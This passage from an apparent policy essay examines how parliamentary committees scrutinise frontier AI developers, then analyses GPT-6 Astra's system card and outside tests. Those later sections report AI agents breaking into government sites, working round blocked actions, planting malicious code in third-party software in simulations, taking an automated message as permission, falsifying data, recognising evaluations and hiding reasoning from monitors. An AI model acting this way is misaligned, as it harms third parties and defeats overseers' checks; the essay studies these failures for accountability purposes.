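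AI developers also hold more data than a committee can read. OpenAI said publicly in the autumn that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, using its own models for much of the reading, on some 7,000 processors. A committee that obtained everything could not read it, so it does better to ask for something narrow, such as the messages in which staff first mentioned that an agent had left its test environment.

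### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A developer can have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence. Security details help thieves, and an account of how a model's biological safeguards fail could help someone bypass them. Committees have several ways to receive such material.

The simplest method is a closed session. US House committees used one in December 2026 to investigate how advanced Nvidia chips had reached China. Leaders of two committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private on 1 December, and questioned its general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Members said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang. For instance, Teter told them that an executive at a customer under investigation for smuggling had asked Huang for a job. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, said Huang had not mentioned this. Huang testified in public to a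 Senate committee on 3 December, as KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports.

Questioning two people separately is an old technique that would work equally well on a developer's chief executive and head of safety. But when the interviews are private, the public hears only what members choose to repeat. Meeks had argued beforehand that a private interview "should not replace a public hearing". Who may attend also matters. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that his committee was left out of the interviews, although its regular briefings had prepared it better than most to ask about export controls.

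Redaction allows a document to be published without its dangerous parts, but the company usually decides which parts are dangerous. Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had removed many important details about the model behind most of the July attack. A committee could reduce this problem by letting a trusted adviser read the full text and judge each cut. Another option is a reading room, where members can see the whole document but can't take anything away. The British government set one up in 2017 for its analyses of how Brexit would affect different industries, and MPs had to leave their phones outside. A reading room works for a forty-page paper, but it would not work for test logs, which members could hardly interpret without an expert beside them.

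Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is also a parliamentary body, designed to handle secret evidence. It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the domestic, foreign and signals intelligence agencies. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it has nine members, drawn from both Houses, and none may be a minister. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each House votes on the nominees from its own membership. The members choose their chair and are bound by the Official Secrets Act. The agencies must give the committee the information it requests unless a minister vetoes the disclosure. The committee sends its reports first to the Prime Minister, who can remove passages that would damage the agencies' work, and asterisks mark the removals in the published version.

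A copy of this committee for frontier AI would solve the problem of trust in the members, but a private developer could still refuse to provide information, because the right to information applies to agencies and ministers. The government would also control when reports were published. In 2019 the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, held back the existing committee's report on Russia until after a general election. A minister who had vouched for a model might be tempted to do the same with a report that found fault with it.

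A June 2026 proposal would give Britain a committee for its defence nuclear programme. Whether this would improve on the older design for intelligence oversight depends on who nominates the members and whether ministers keep a veto. Both designs have the same limitation when applied to AI. The state owns intelligence files and warhead plans, so it can choose to show them to a few cleared politicians. Most of what a committee would want to know about a frontier model belongs to a company, so vetted members would also need a statutory right to the company's papers.

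### The oath and the hearings of 2026

British committees can put witnesses under oath but seldom do. Lying to a committee is always a contempt, and is also perjury if the witness is under oath. The Australian Senate's rules also make false evidence a contempt, which the Senate can punish with the fines and prison terms in the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a congressional investigation can be a crime even without an oath.

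An oath deters lies about facts, but it does much less for statements about intentions and probabilities, and most safety claims are of that kind. In New York, with the witnesses under oath, Menin asked four companies to promise not to release a model that had failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not picked. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). Under that promise, the company could still release a model that had failed an outside evaluation if it judged the model safe. Google's Alice Friend was more forthcoming about the limits of the science, saying there was no sufficiently rigorous basis for assigning precise probabilities to some catastrophic risks.

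On 6 October, Australia's joint select committee on AI, chaired by Labor's Jo Briskey, heard evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic in Sydney. OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had got into at least five federal and state government websites. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew in from the United States but offered only modest new facts. He said that alignment work now took a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's computing power, and that OpenAI had delayed telling the government because it wanted to understand the facts first. More usefully, he admitted that the response "was not good enough" and agreed that the June breach of the Medicare portal "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency in September.

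He also said that OpenAI had found no further Australian incidents. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, speaking by video link, said his company had found none at all, "and we have looked". Nobody on the committee could check either statement. A search of the government's own records might not reveal an intrusion because, as Kwon had just agreed, the government might never have noticed it.

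On 13 October, Britain's business committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, heard the four developers it had invited, four former employees turned whistleblowers, and senior officials. The developers disclosed little. Their most specific disclosure was OpenAI's explanation for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. LBC reported that OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon also presented that decision as evidence that the company was not "racing to the bottom". He and Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith promised to act if the intelligence agencies or the AI Security Institute brought them evidence that a model was dangerous. But TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports them saying that a developer cannot always switch off a model that another company is hosting. Booth-Smith's promise also depended on the evidence being convincing, which Anthropic would judge.

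Google DeepMind's Owen Larter and Meta's Rob Sherman both conceded that voluntary commitments were not enough, but neither would endorse a binding law. Officials made the most important admissions. Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole British regime was voluntary for now. Henry de Zoete, the AI Security Institute's director, said it could not stop a company from releasing a model that it thought dangerous, and that it did not certify, approve or reject models. Eight days earlier in New York, Dwyer had defended OpenAI's evaluations partly by pointing to its work with the British and American governments. De Zoete's answer shows that such a statement is not evidence of British approval.

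Byrne told *Wired* that the hearing was meant to expose the differences between the companies and to demonstrate that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. It did expose the differences, but it did not really test whether self-regulation could be trusted, because Byrne, as chair, had decided beforehand what it would demonstrate. The developers' concessions therefore deserve more weight than the committee's framing of them.

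Senator Hawley, a Republican like the President, chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he sent OpenAI a six-page letter with 16 questions and a demand for records by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had continued testing after it detected rogue behaviour. The chair and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee had written a gentler letter on 31 July, in which they looked forward to working with industry (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

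Hawley's letter relied heavily on an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment for the work. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that they looked mainly at one week in July, did not review OpenAI's own investigation, and did not establish when the company learned what its agents were doing. By Hawley's account, they also could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. The charge of recklessness depended on when OpenAI learned of the agents' activity, so a demand for internal documents was the right way to find out.

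OpenAI responded publicly that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (Business Standard, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It is unclear what the company gave Hawley by the deadline. On 30 September, the day before the deadline, he held a hearing whose witnesses included METR's president, Chris Painter. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter asked for more public disclosure of incidents and that the hearing ended with no agreement on next steps. Hawley had made similar demands of OpenAI and four other companies a year earlier, over chatbots and children (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

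The chairs of all three of these inquiries came from the governing party. Earlier in the year, however, Lord Alton, a peer who sits with no party, chaired the British Joint Committee on Human Rights when it heard Microsoft and Meta on 25 February, after an earlier session with Google. Microsoft and Meta praised Britain's approach and asked for more consistent rules between countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The session was milder than Byrne's, but it took place before the summer's incidents, so the comparison is weak evidence that the chair's party made a difference.

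### Whistleblowers and privilege

A committee that cannot enter a developer's offices can still interview its former employees. According to SCL's summary of the report by Byrne's committee, the four former employees who spoke to it questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. In New York, Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, said he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI.

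Coxon's forecast, unlike the testimony about contracts, is an informed opinion that other informed people dispute. Former employees know better than outsiders what happened inside the company, such as which test it skipped, who objected, and where the email is. These details let a committee request specific documents. Leaks to journalists can help in the same way. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI whose first question drew on a staff member's remark to *Time* about how the July incident looked from inside the company.

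Parliamentary privilege makes such evidence possible in Britain. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 stops courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, including evidence that a committee has accepted. A developer therefore cannot sue a former employee in a British court for breaking a confidentiality agreement when giving that evidence to MPs. The protection does not apply if the employee later repeats the evidence to a reporter. In Australia, the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 makes it an offence to punish a witness for giving evidence. The equivalent clause in the US Constitution protects members of Congress and their aides but not witnesses, who have to rely on other laws.

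Parliamentary privilege does not protect witnesses abroad. American courts are not bound by the Bill of Rights of 1689, and many people who leave frontier developers have American contracts. Kramer had to explain to the judge in California what he had done in London. Privilege also protects companies. If a developer misled a committee about a model's safety, someone suing it later in Britain could not ask the court to find that its evidence to MPs was false. It would be up to Parliament to punish the lie, and its penalties are weak.

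### The report and the government's reply

After a hearing, committees usually write to witnesses about the questions they dodged, then write their report. The business committee's *Guardrails for Growth*, published in November 2026, identified ten weaknesses in British safeguards, several of which correspond to testimony given a month earlier. De Zoete could not stop a release, so the committee asked for a regulator that could delay or prohibit releases, pause risky training and suspend services. The developers could not always recall a model, so the committee asked for stronger safeguards before any irreversible release. It also called for protected channels for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, which OpenAI had said it could accept.

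The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. These requirements would go into an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee did not try to decide whether any particular model was safe, which was sensible given the evidence it had.

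British governments are expected to answer a select committee's report within two months, which in this case means by January 2027. They must reply, but they can simply "note" a recommendation without agreeing to it. The Australian Senate asks for an answer within three months, but the government overran that limit by more than a year with the 2024 report on AI. An American administration has no general duty to answer a congressional report. Developers in all three countries have no general duty to answer either, even when a report is mostly about them.

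## Whether opposition chairs make scrutiny better

The case for opposition chairs is based on incentives. An opposition chair gains when a government failure becomes public, because voters may punish the ministers responsible. The chair will therefore choose subjects that ministers would rather avoid, and more failures will come to light. A governing-party chair who did the same would hurt colleagues and perhaps lose the chance of a ministerial job.

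Practitioners make the same argument. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's *Handbook on Parliamentary Financial Oversight* lists "Appoint an Opposition PAC Chair" (a PAC is a public accounts committee) under the heading of motivation, separately from its advice on capacity. Even if opposition chairs are more motivated, their committees may not achieve more.

### What the chair stands to gain

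A chair on the government's side can have reasons to keep quiet. In the Australian state of Victoria in 2006, the chair of the Public Accounts and Estimates Committee, a former government minister, deleted 30 pages from the committee's report on public-private partnerships. *An Analysis of the Sources of Public Accounts* (2017) mentions the controversy as an example of conflict between audit work and politics. The incentive argument predicts this behaviour, though one episode doesn't establish a pattern.

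An opposition chair is less certain to gain from exposing a private company's failure than the government's. If a developer's safety claim turns out to be false, ministers suffer only if they praised the model, bought it or declined to regulate it. Voters also have to understand what went wrong. It is easy to understand that OpenAI's agents got into a Medicare portal, but few people would follow an argument about how a developer estimated a rare biological risk. A chair who wants votes will therefore probably investigate the portal, even if the bad estimate is more dangerous.

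### Evidence from government bills

The best evidence that opposition chairs act on their incentives comes from research on legislation. In *Government dominance and the role of opposition in parliamentary democracies*, König, Lin and Silva (2023) examined 7,416 government bills from Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, dating from between 1980 and 2015. They recorded whether each bill had at least one proposed amendment, and about half did. They then used expert surveys of party positions to estimate how the odds of a proposed amendment changed with the committee chair's party, that party's distance from the bill, and its distance from the other opposition parties.

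Bills were more likely to attract amendments under an opposition chair who disagreed with them, provided that the other opposition parties held similar views to the chair's. Neither an opposition chair nor a chair's disagreement with the bill was enough alone. This fits how an eleven-member committee works, since an opposition chair can achieve little without the other non-government MPs. If opposition parties disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, reserving the chair for the opposition may improve scrutiny much less than supporters expect.

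This study measures activity. It counts amendments whether or not they passed, and the governments got at least 91% of their bills through in all three countries. An earlier study by Fortunato, Martin and Vanberg comes closer to measuring an outcome. *Committee Chairs and Legislative Review in Parliamentary Democracies* traced the histories of 1,100 government bills in three parliamentary democracies and found that holding the chair significantly strengthened the opposition's ability to review them. As König and colleagues describe it, bills were more likely to change substantively under an opposition chair. Those changes are a real result, although they may make the law worse.

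Comparisons between countries can mislead because stable democracies may be both more willing to give chairs to the opposition and better at scrutiny for other reasons. König and colleagues deal with this fairly well. They study three established democracies that all share out chairs in proportion to seats, and their statistical model allows for fixed differences between the countries. A further check allows for differences between policy areas. A doubt remains because an opposition party with some say over which committees it chairs may pick those where it already intended to fight, and the bills there would have attracted amendments anyway.

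It is also unclear how chairs could have this effect. *The allocation of committee chairs and the oversight of coalition cabinets*, a study of Belgium, notes that most Western European chairs have rather limited formal powers and probably little capacity to influence their committees. It also cites work by Ulrich Sieberer and Daniel Höhmann on "shadow" chairs, where one governing party chairs the committee that oversees a coalition partner's ministry. They found no sign that shadow chairs are more common where chairs have more formal power. If chairing a committee were a strong means of control, one would expect parties to want shadow chairs most in those places. The influence may be mostly informal, through directing staff and writing first drafts, or part of the measured effect may come from parties choosing their committees.

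Researchers disagree about whether a chair from a junior governing party would do as well as one from the opposition. Fortunato, Martin and Vanberg found that governing parties' ability to monitor their allies did not depend on holding the chair. But Krauss, Praprotnik and Thürk (2021), in *Extra-coalitional policy bargaining*, found that committees in 15 German state parliaments were more likely to change a bill if the chair came from the minister's coalition partner, though they did not test opposition chairs. König and colleagues found that a partner's chair brought more amendments only when the opposition was unlikely to support them, presumably because the partner did not want to hand the opposition a victory over the coalition.

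Scrutinising AI safety claims is very different from scrutinising bills. An MP can propose an amendment after reading a bill, but checking the claims in a system card also requires the developer's test logs, which the MP doesn't have. The legislative studies support the view that opposition chairs are more willing to challenge a government, but they offer no evidence that such chairs are better at finding out whether something is true.

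### Evidence from public accounts committees

Public accounts committees are a closer comparison, because they check claims about what happened to money. Pelizzo's *Organization, mandate, performance* (2013) reports that David McGee's book *The Overseers* (2002), based on a survey of these committees across the Commonwealth, called opposition chairs essential to success. The World Bank Institute surveyed committees again in 2002, sending a questionnaire to 51 national, state and provincial parliaments in Asia, Australasia, Canada and the United Kingdom. *Scrutinizing public expenditures*, by Stapenhurst, Sahgal and colleagues, used the data to extend McGee's analysis.

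Later work with the same survey produced more mixed results. In *What Makes Public Accounts Committees Work*, Pelizzo and Stapenhurst (2006) found that formal powers led to success only under certain conditions. Success also depended on how members behaved, whether the committee had independent sources of information, and the media. In a 2011 study, Pelizzo disputed the importance of the chair's party and found that having opposition members on the committee strongly influenced how many meetings it held and how many reports it produced. The Commonwealth handbook seems to allow for this, since its next recommendation after an opposition chair is to avoid a government majority.

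Evidence from Africa is the most difficult for supporters of opposition chairs to explain. For *Public Accounts Committees in Eastern and Southern Africa*, Pelizzo and Kinyondo (2014) surveyed chairs and clerks from eleven parliaments in 2013. Opposition members chaired eight of the ten public accounts committees in parliaments with parties, compared with about 70% worldwide. The region's committees met on 66 to 78 days a year on average, while committees elsewhere had averaged 46 meetings in three years. Yet local analysts and newspapers generally considered most of the region's committees ineffective.

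The regional figures give some support to the incentive argument. The two committees with government chairs, in Malawi and South Sudan, met on about 20 and 50 days a year, and most of the opposition-chaired committees met more often. But Botswana's committee, which had an opposition chair, met least often, on eight days. South Sudan had been independent for less than two years, so its committee differed from the others in much more than the chair's party. The survey is far too small to separate the effect of the chair's party from the effects of other differences.

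The number of meetings is a poor measure of a committee's success. Pelizzo and Kinyondo warn that some committees may have met because members received an allowance for attending. Governments in several of these countries refused to give their committees complete financial information, and Uganda's prime minister did not appear when the committee wanted to question him about money missing from his office. Botswana's ruling party disciplined members to keep them to the party line. An opposition chair could do little about any of this, and a body overseeing AI safety claims could face similar refusals if it asked a company such as OpenAI for incident logs.

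Asian committees show a similar gap between effort and results. Six reported their chair's party, and five of those had an opposition chair. Pelizzo found that committees in the region held more meetings and hearings than those elsewhere but completed fewer inquiries and produced fewer reports. Some of the survey answers look unreliable, since Nepal reported that its committee had an opposition chair but no opposition members.

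Other surveys are closer to opinion polls. For CPA UK's *Self-reflections from Public Accounts Committees, Two Years On*, 52 committees rated themselves on nine benchmarks, including their independence from government. Members can usefully say what they lack, such as staff or money, but a committee used to obeying ministers may not notice that it lacks independence.

The research gives reasonable support to the idea that opposition chairs encourage challenge, but very little to the idea that more failures come to light as a result. Measuring that result properly would mean comparing the failures a committee exposed with those it could have exposed, and nobody knows how many it could have exposed. Some researchers judge these committees by the misspent funds that a government recovers, which can be traced through accounts. This kind of measure is harder to apply to safety claims, because an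 undetected flaw may leave no trace until it causes harm.

### The critical chairs of 2026

The 2026 hearings appear to contradict the incentive argument, because Byrne, Briskey and Hawley all came from governing parties. The hearings show that a chair from a governing party can press a developer hard.

The chair's party may still matter, because these chairs took little political risk in pressing a developer. OpenAI is an American company, so questioning it did not mean confronting party colleagues, and the incidents had already made it unpopular. The subject did not yet divide the parties, and in Australia both sides had backed creating the committee. Ministers in both countries were also moving towards firmer rules that autumn, so a critical committee was supporting a change they already favoured.

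The whole House had elected Byrne, so he also did not owe his chair to the Labour whips. If elected chairs are independent enough, Britain may already get much of the benefit expected from reserving the chair for the opposition. Electing the chair and reserving it for the opposition are separate protections, and Byrne's inquiry is better evidence for electing the chair.

Hawley is harder for supporters of opposition chairs to explain, because his own party's President had dismissed international guardrails on AI. But American senators do not depend on the President for their careers the way British MPs depend on the Prime Minister for ministerial jobs. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah is probably the best counterexample, because her committee's question about American influence on the missing AI bill could embarrass her own party's government.

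These cases also have a selection problem, because only inquiries that took place are visible. If a governing-party chair decided against investigating a model that ministers had bought, there would be no hearing to count. A fairer test would need a minister who had publicly vouched for a model and a chair who suspected it was unsafe, and none of the three inquiries began that way.

### Partisan attack and agreed reports

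Critics worry that opposition chairs will use scrutiny to campaign, which is a serious concern for safety claims. A chair who gains by exposing a failure also gains, at least for a while, by announcing one that did not happen. Some safety claims are true, and a chair who could never say so would be of little use to the public. Developers who expect an attack will also send lawyers when they might otherwise have sent engineers.

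O'Dea (2017), writing as chair of the Public Accounts Committee in New South Wales, put impartiality first among six factors in a committee's success. He contrasted such committees with the opposition's "WasteWatch" groups, which look for government waste with an openly political agenda, less structure and no secretariat. The contrast also suggests a reply to the critics, which is that an opposition MP who chairs a committee is constrained by neutral staff and the need to work with government members, unlike one who runs a WasteWatch group.

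In Britain, the main constraint on opposition chairs is the custom of agreed reports, since a chair who wants a finding to carry weight must first win over government members. Pakistan's institute for parliamentary services (PIPS, 2026) presents the country's opposition-chaired Public Accounts Committee as an example of bipartisan leadership on the British model. The institute reports that over the past decade audit backlogs shrank and the committee and the auditor general cooperated more closely. The committee's secretariat also became more professional in that time, so it is hard to tell how much the chair contributed.

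When a committee seeks unanimity, the government members who can stop a false accusation can also soften a true one, and a chair who needs their agreement may avoid subjects where agreement is unlikely. This weakens the middle step of the incentive argument, because the more the chair needs consensus, the less free they are to choose harder subjects. The chair can also write letters and give interviews without the members' agreement.

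Public accounts committees make agreement easier by avoiding some questions. Pelizzo notes that in South Asia they do not normally consider the reasons for a government's policy, but they can criticise waste in carrying it out. A committee on AI could limit its questions in a similar way. Members from different parties might agree that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, even if they disagreed about whether the remaining risk was worth taking. An opposition chair would probably do most good on such factual questions, where the evidence leaves less room for partisanship.

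Having a chair from the governing party does not guarantee good relations between a committee and the department it scrutinises. People interviewed for the Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* said that committees and departments too often treated each other as "the enemy". The think tank found a particularly unproductive relationship between the Ministry of Defence and the Defence Committee in the parliament that ended in 2015, when Conservatives chaired the committee throughout under a Conservative prime minister.

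### An opposition with ties to a developer

An opposition chair can have something to lose when a developer looks bad, contrary to the assumption behind the incentive argument. Lord Booth-Smith, who spoke for Anthropic at Byrne's hearing, had been chief of staff to Rishi Sunak, the last Conservative prime minister. Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic in 2025, while he was still a Conservative MP. Neither appointment shows that a Conservative chair would be lenient with the company, but a rule based only on whether a party is in government would not account for such ties.

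An opposition party may also have its own record to defend. The Conservatives were in government in 2023 when developers voluntarily promised at Bletchley Park to submit models for testing. A Conservative chair who investigated why that promise had no legal force would have to start with Conservative ministers' decisions. A party that expects to win the next election also has a reason to avoid antagonising these companies, since it will soon want them to build data centres.

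British rules worsen this problem for the Public Accounts Committee by reserving its chair for the official Opposition, usually the party that governed last. The Backbench Business Committee's rule, which allows a chair from any party outside government, would let MPs choose someone whose party has less of a record in government to defend. A developer could still court the smaller parties, though.

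## How technical checkers test a safety claim

A technical checker's main job is to turn a broad safety claim into narrower statements that committee members can judge. Members can't usefully vote on whether a model is safe, but they can judge, for example, how often it broke a rule in a known set of tests, provided that someone competent ran the tests and explains what they leave out.

### Taking one claim apart

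OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that the model is stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at "staying within its authorized scope". This matters because models that went beyond their assigned tasks had caused the summer's break-ins. But the claim sets no absolute standard, so the model could meet it and still overstep far too often. The claim also combines several assertions that need different evidence.

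| Part of the claim | Evidence needed | Access needed | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra oversteps less than Sol on OpenAI's tests | Number of runs and failures for both models, and a rerun by outsiders | Both models without safeguards, and the test tasks | Astra did better on these tests |
| OpenAI did not train Astra on the tests | Dates, training records, accounts from those who built the tests | Internal records and staff interviews | The records show no sign of it |
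| The improvement carries over to new situations | Tests that OpenAI did not design | Model without safeguards, with its reasoning visible | Astra overstepped at a stated rate in the situations tested |
| The improvement holds in real use | A record of what the model did, including cases that no monitor flagged | Internal logs | Astra overstepped at a stated rate in the period and sample examined |
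| Safeguards stop the remaining failures | Determined attempts to get past them | Public model, and logs of blocked actions | These testers failed to get past them in the time they had |

The last row goes beyond the wording of the claim, but the public only gets Astra with its safeguards on, so legislators will care about both.

OpenAI published good evidence from its own tests for the comparison between Sol and Astra. In one test, after a second model blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. Another test included forbidden shortcuts, or honeypots, near very hard hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra did less well in ordinary office work, where it looked for a way round barriers such as access errors in 19% of runs, against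 64% for Sol.

OpenAI ran these tests without the released model's safeguards, so the results concern the model's own tendencies. A checker with only the public model could not isolate those tendencies, because a filter might block a bad action before anyone saw the model attempt it. OpenAI also says it built the blocked-action and barrier tests after it finished training Astra. If so, Astra could not have been trained on those tests, which would be the simplest way to inflate its score, but an outsider would need the training records to confirm this.

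To estimate behaviour in real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents and let each model take the final turn. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Such a gap would very rarely arise by chance. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. A checker with access to the logs could test this by reading a sample of unflagged turns by hand.

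### How many clean runs are enough

Astra's perfect record with the honeypots is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI cautions that this record does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. The reason is partly statistical, and a committee can do the arithmetic itself.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

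(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% or higher would get that result less than one time in twenty. To support a claim of "under 1 in 10,000", a checker needs about 30,000 clean runs. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a widely used product, since a model that performs a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times.

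Results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, show how easily a small test can miss a real failure. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task, and the system card reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A checker who stopped at 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also did 20,000 runs with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing in those runs. The rule of three puts the failure rate under those prompts below 0.015%. Without the explanation, the rate was 0.17%, about eleven times that bound. The 20,000 clean runs therefore support a safety claim only for prompts that include the explanation.

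Checkers also have to consider whether their test runs are independent. If they run each of 100 scenarios five times, and all five runs of a scenario always come out alike, the 500 runs contain no more information than 100 would. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, not 0.6%.

### When the model recognises the test

The rule of three assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use, and they rarely are. Test designers pick hard or tempting cases because ordinary ones would produce too few failures to study. A high failure rate on such cases does not predict how often users will see a failure, and a clean record on office tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave when stuck on an impossible hacking problem.

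Clean test runs are less informative if the model can recognise tests, and adding more runs does not fix this. Suppose the model recognises half of the tests and always behaves perfectly in those. Only 150 of 300 clean runs are then informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%. If it recognises every test, the 300 runs give no upper bound.

Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Nobody knows how often Astra actually recognised the test, because a model could do so without writing it down. Apollo concluded that, with only three days of testing and so much awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

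A model may also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, because it believes the people and systems around it are not real. This possibility complicates the most important outside check of the Astra claim.

### The AI Security Institute's tests of Astra

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders while working on a hacking exercise. Models had done this in several real incidents that summer, including one during the institute's own testing. The institute ran the new tests entirely in simulation (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). OpenAI gave it access to Astra's full chain of thought. The institute switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that normally block such attacks, to see what the model itself would do.

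The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios. In each, the instructions listed the computers Astra was allowed to attack, earlier attempts had failed, and someone appeared to have left an internet connection on by accident. Another AI model simulated the computer systems and any people Astra contacted. The institute ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, and counted how often Astra tried to plant malicious code in open-source software unrelated to the exercise.

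Astra did so in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on fewer scenarios. On these tests, the newer model was worse at staying within its scope, the reverse of what OpenAI had claimed. Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI's honeypots were two planted services close to the exercise, while the institute's targets were third parties on a simulated internet. A model could learn to leave the planted services alone without learning to do the same for third parties. But a claim that holds on the developer's tests and fails on the institute's is too broad as worded.

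The institute then tested whether clearer instructions would help. It took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempts fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to come from assuming that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed, which a careful user can partly prevent. A standard 95% interval for the remaining rate runs from about 2% to 20%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the runs came from only ten scenarios.

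In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. An automated message always told it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A committee might reasonably find this more troubling than the headline rate, because a developer could present a model's requests for permission as proof of good behaviour.

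Souly and colleagues identify simulation awareness as their main limitation. Astra often questioned whether its surroundings were real. It sometimes spotted genuine mistakes in the simulation, and sometimes cited them as a reason to attack. Simulation awareness may explain part of the increase from one model to the next. But Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its grounds for suspicion were false. In one case, it miscounted the characters in a string and treated the result as proof that its surroundings were fake.

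The system card also includes results from an earlier, less realistic version of the tests, in which Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. If Astra attacked mainly because it detected the simulation, we would expect the more realistic version to lower the rate, but the rate rose. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since the institute also changed other things and the two versions may not count exactly the same acts.

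AISI could not tell whether Astra would do any of this outside a simulation, or how much OpenAI's classifiers would have stopped. The test covered one narrow type of misbehaviour. Some runs ended before Astra had finished its attempt, so a longer test would probably have produced higher rates. AISI posted the results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released Astra. The system card had given AISI's early figures for Astra but none for Sol, so readers on release day could not tell that the comparison between the two might be reversed.

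### What behaviour cannot show

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model which hides a dangerous aim whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model with no such aim. No number of behavioural tests can tell the two apart. They call assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, although the claim may still be true.

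The objection is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for limited claims, such as those about bias, and can show that a model has a capability. For example, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a December 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra and a newer version took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. This shows that the models have the capability, but not that they would succeed against a real company, because the institute had switched off their safeguards and the network had no human defenders. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a checker who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure at least half the time and might have told a committee that the model lacked the ability.

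One reply to the objection is that most of the claims a committee has to judge are about conduct, not hidden aims. The institute cast serious doubt on OpenAI's claim about scope by looking at what Astra did and wrote. A behavioural test can find a dangerous tendency, though it cannot prove that none exists. This reply is sound, but it leaves out failures that nobody has thought to test for. The institute designed its Astra tests around incidents that had already happened. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the institute considers finding new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

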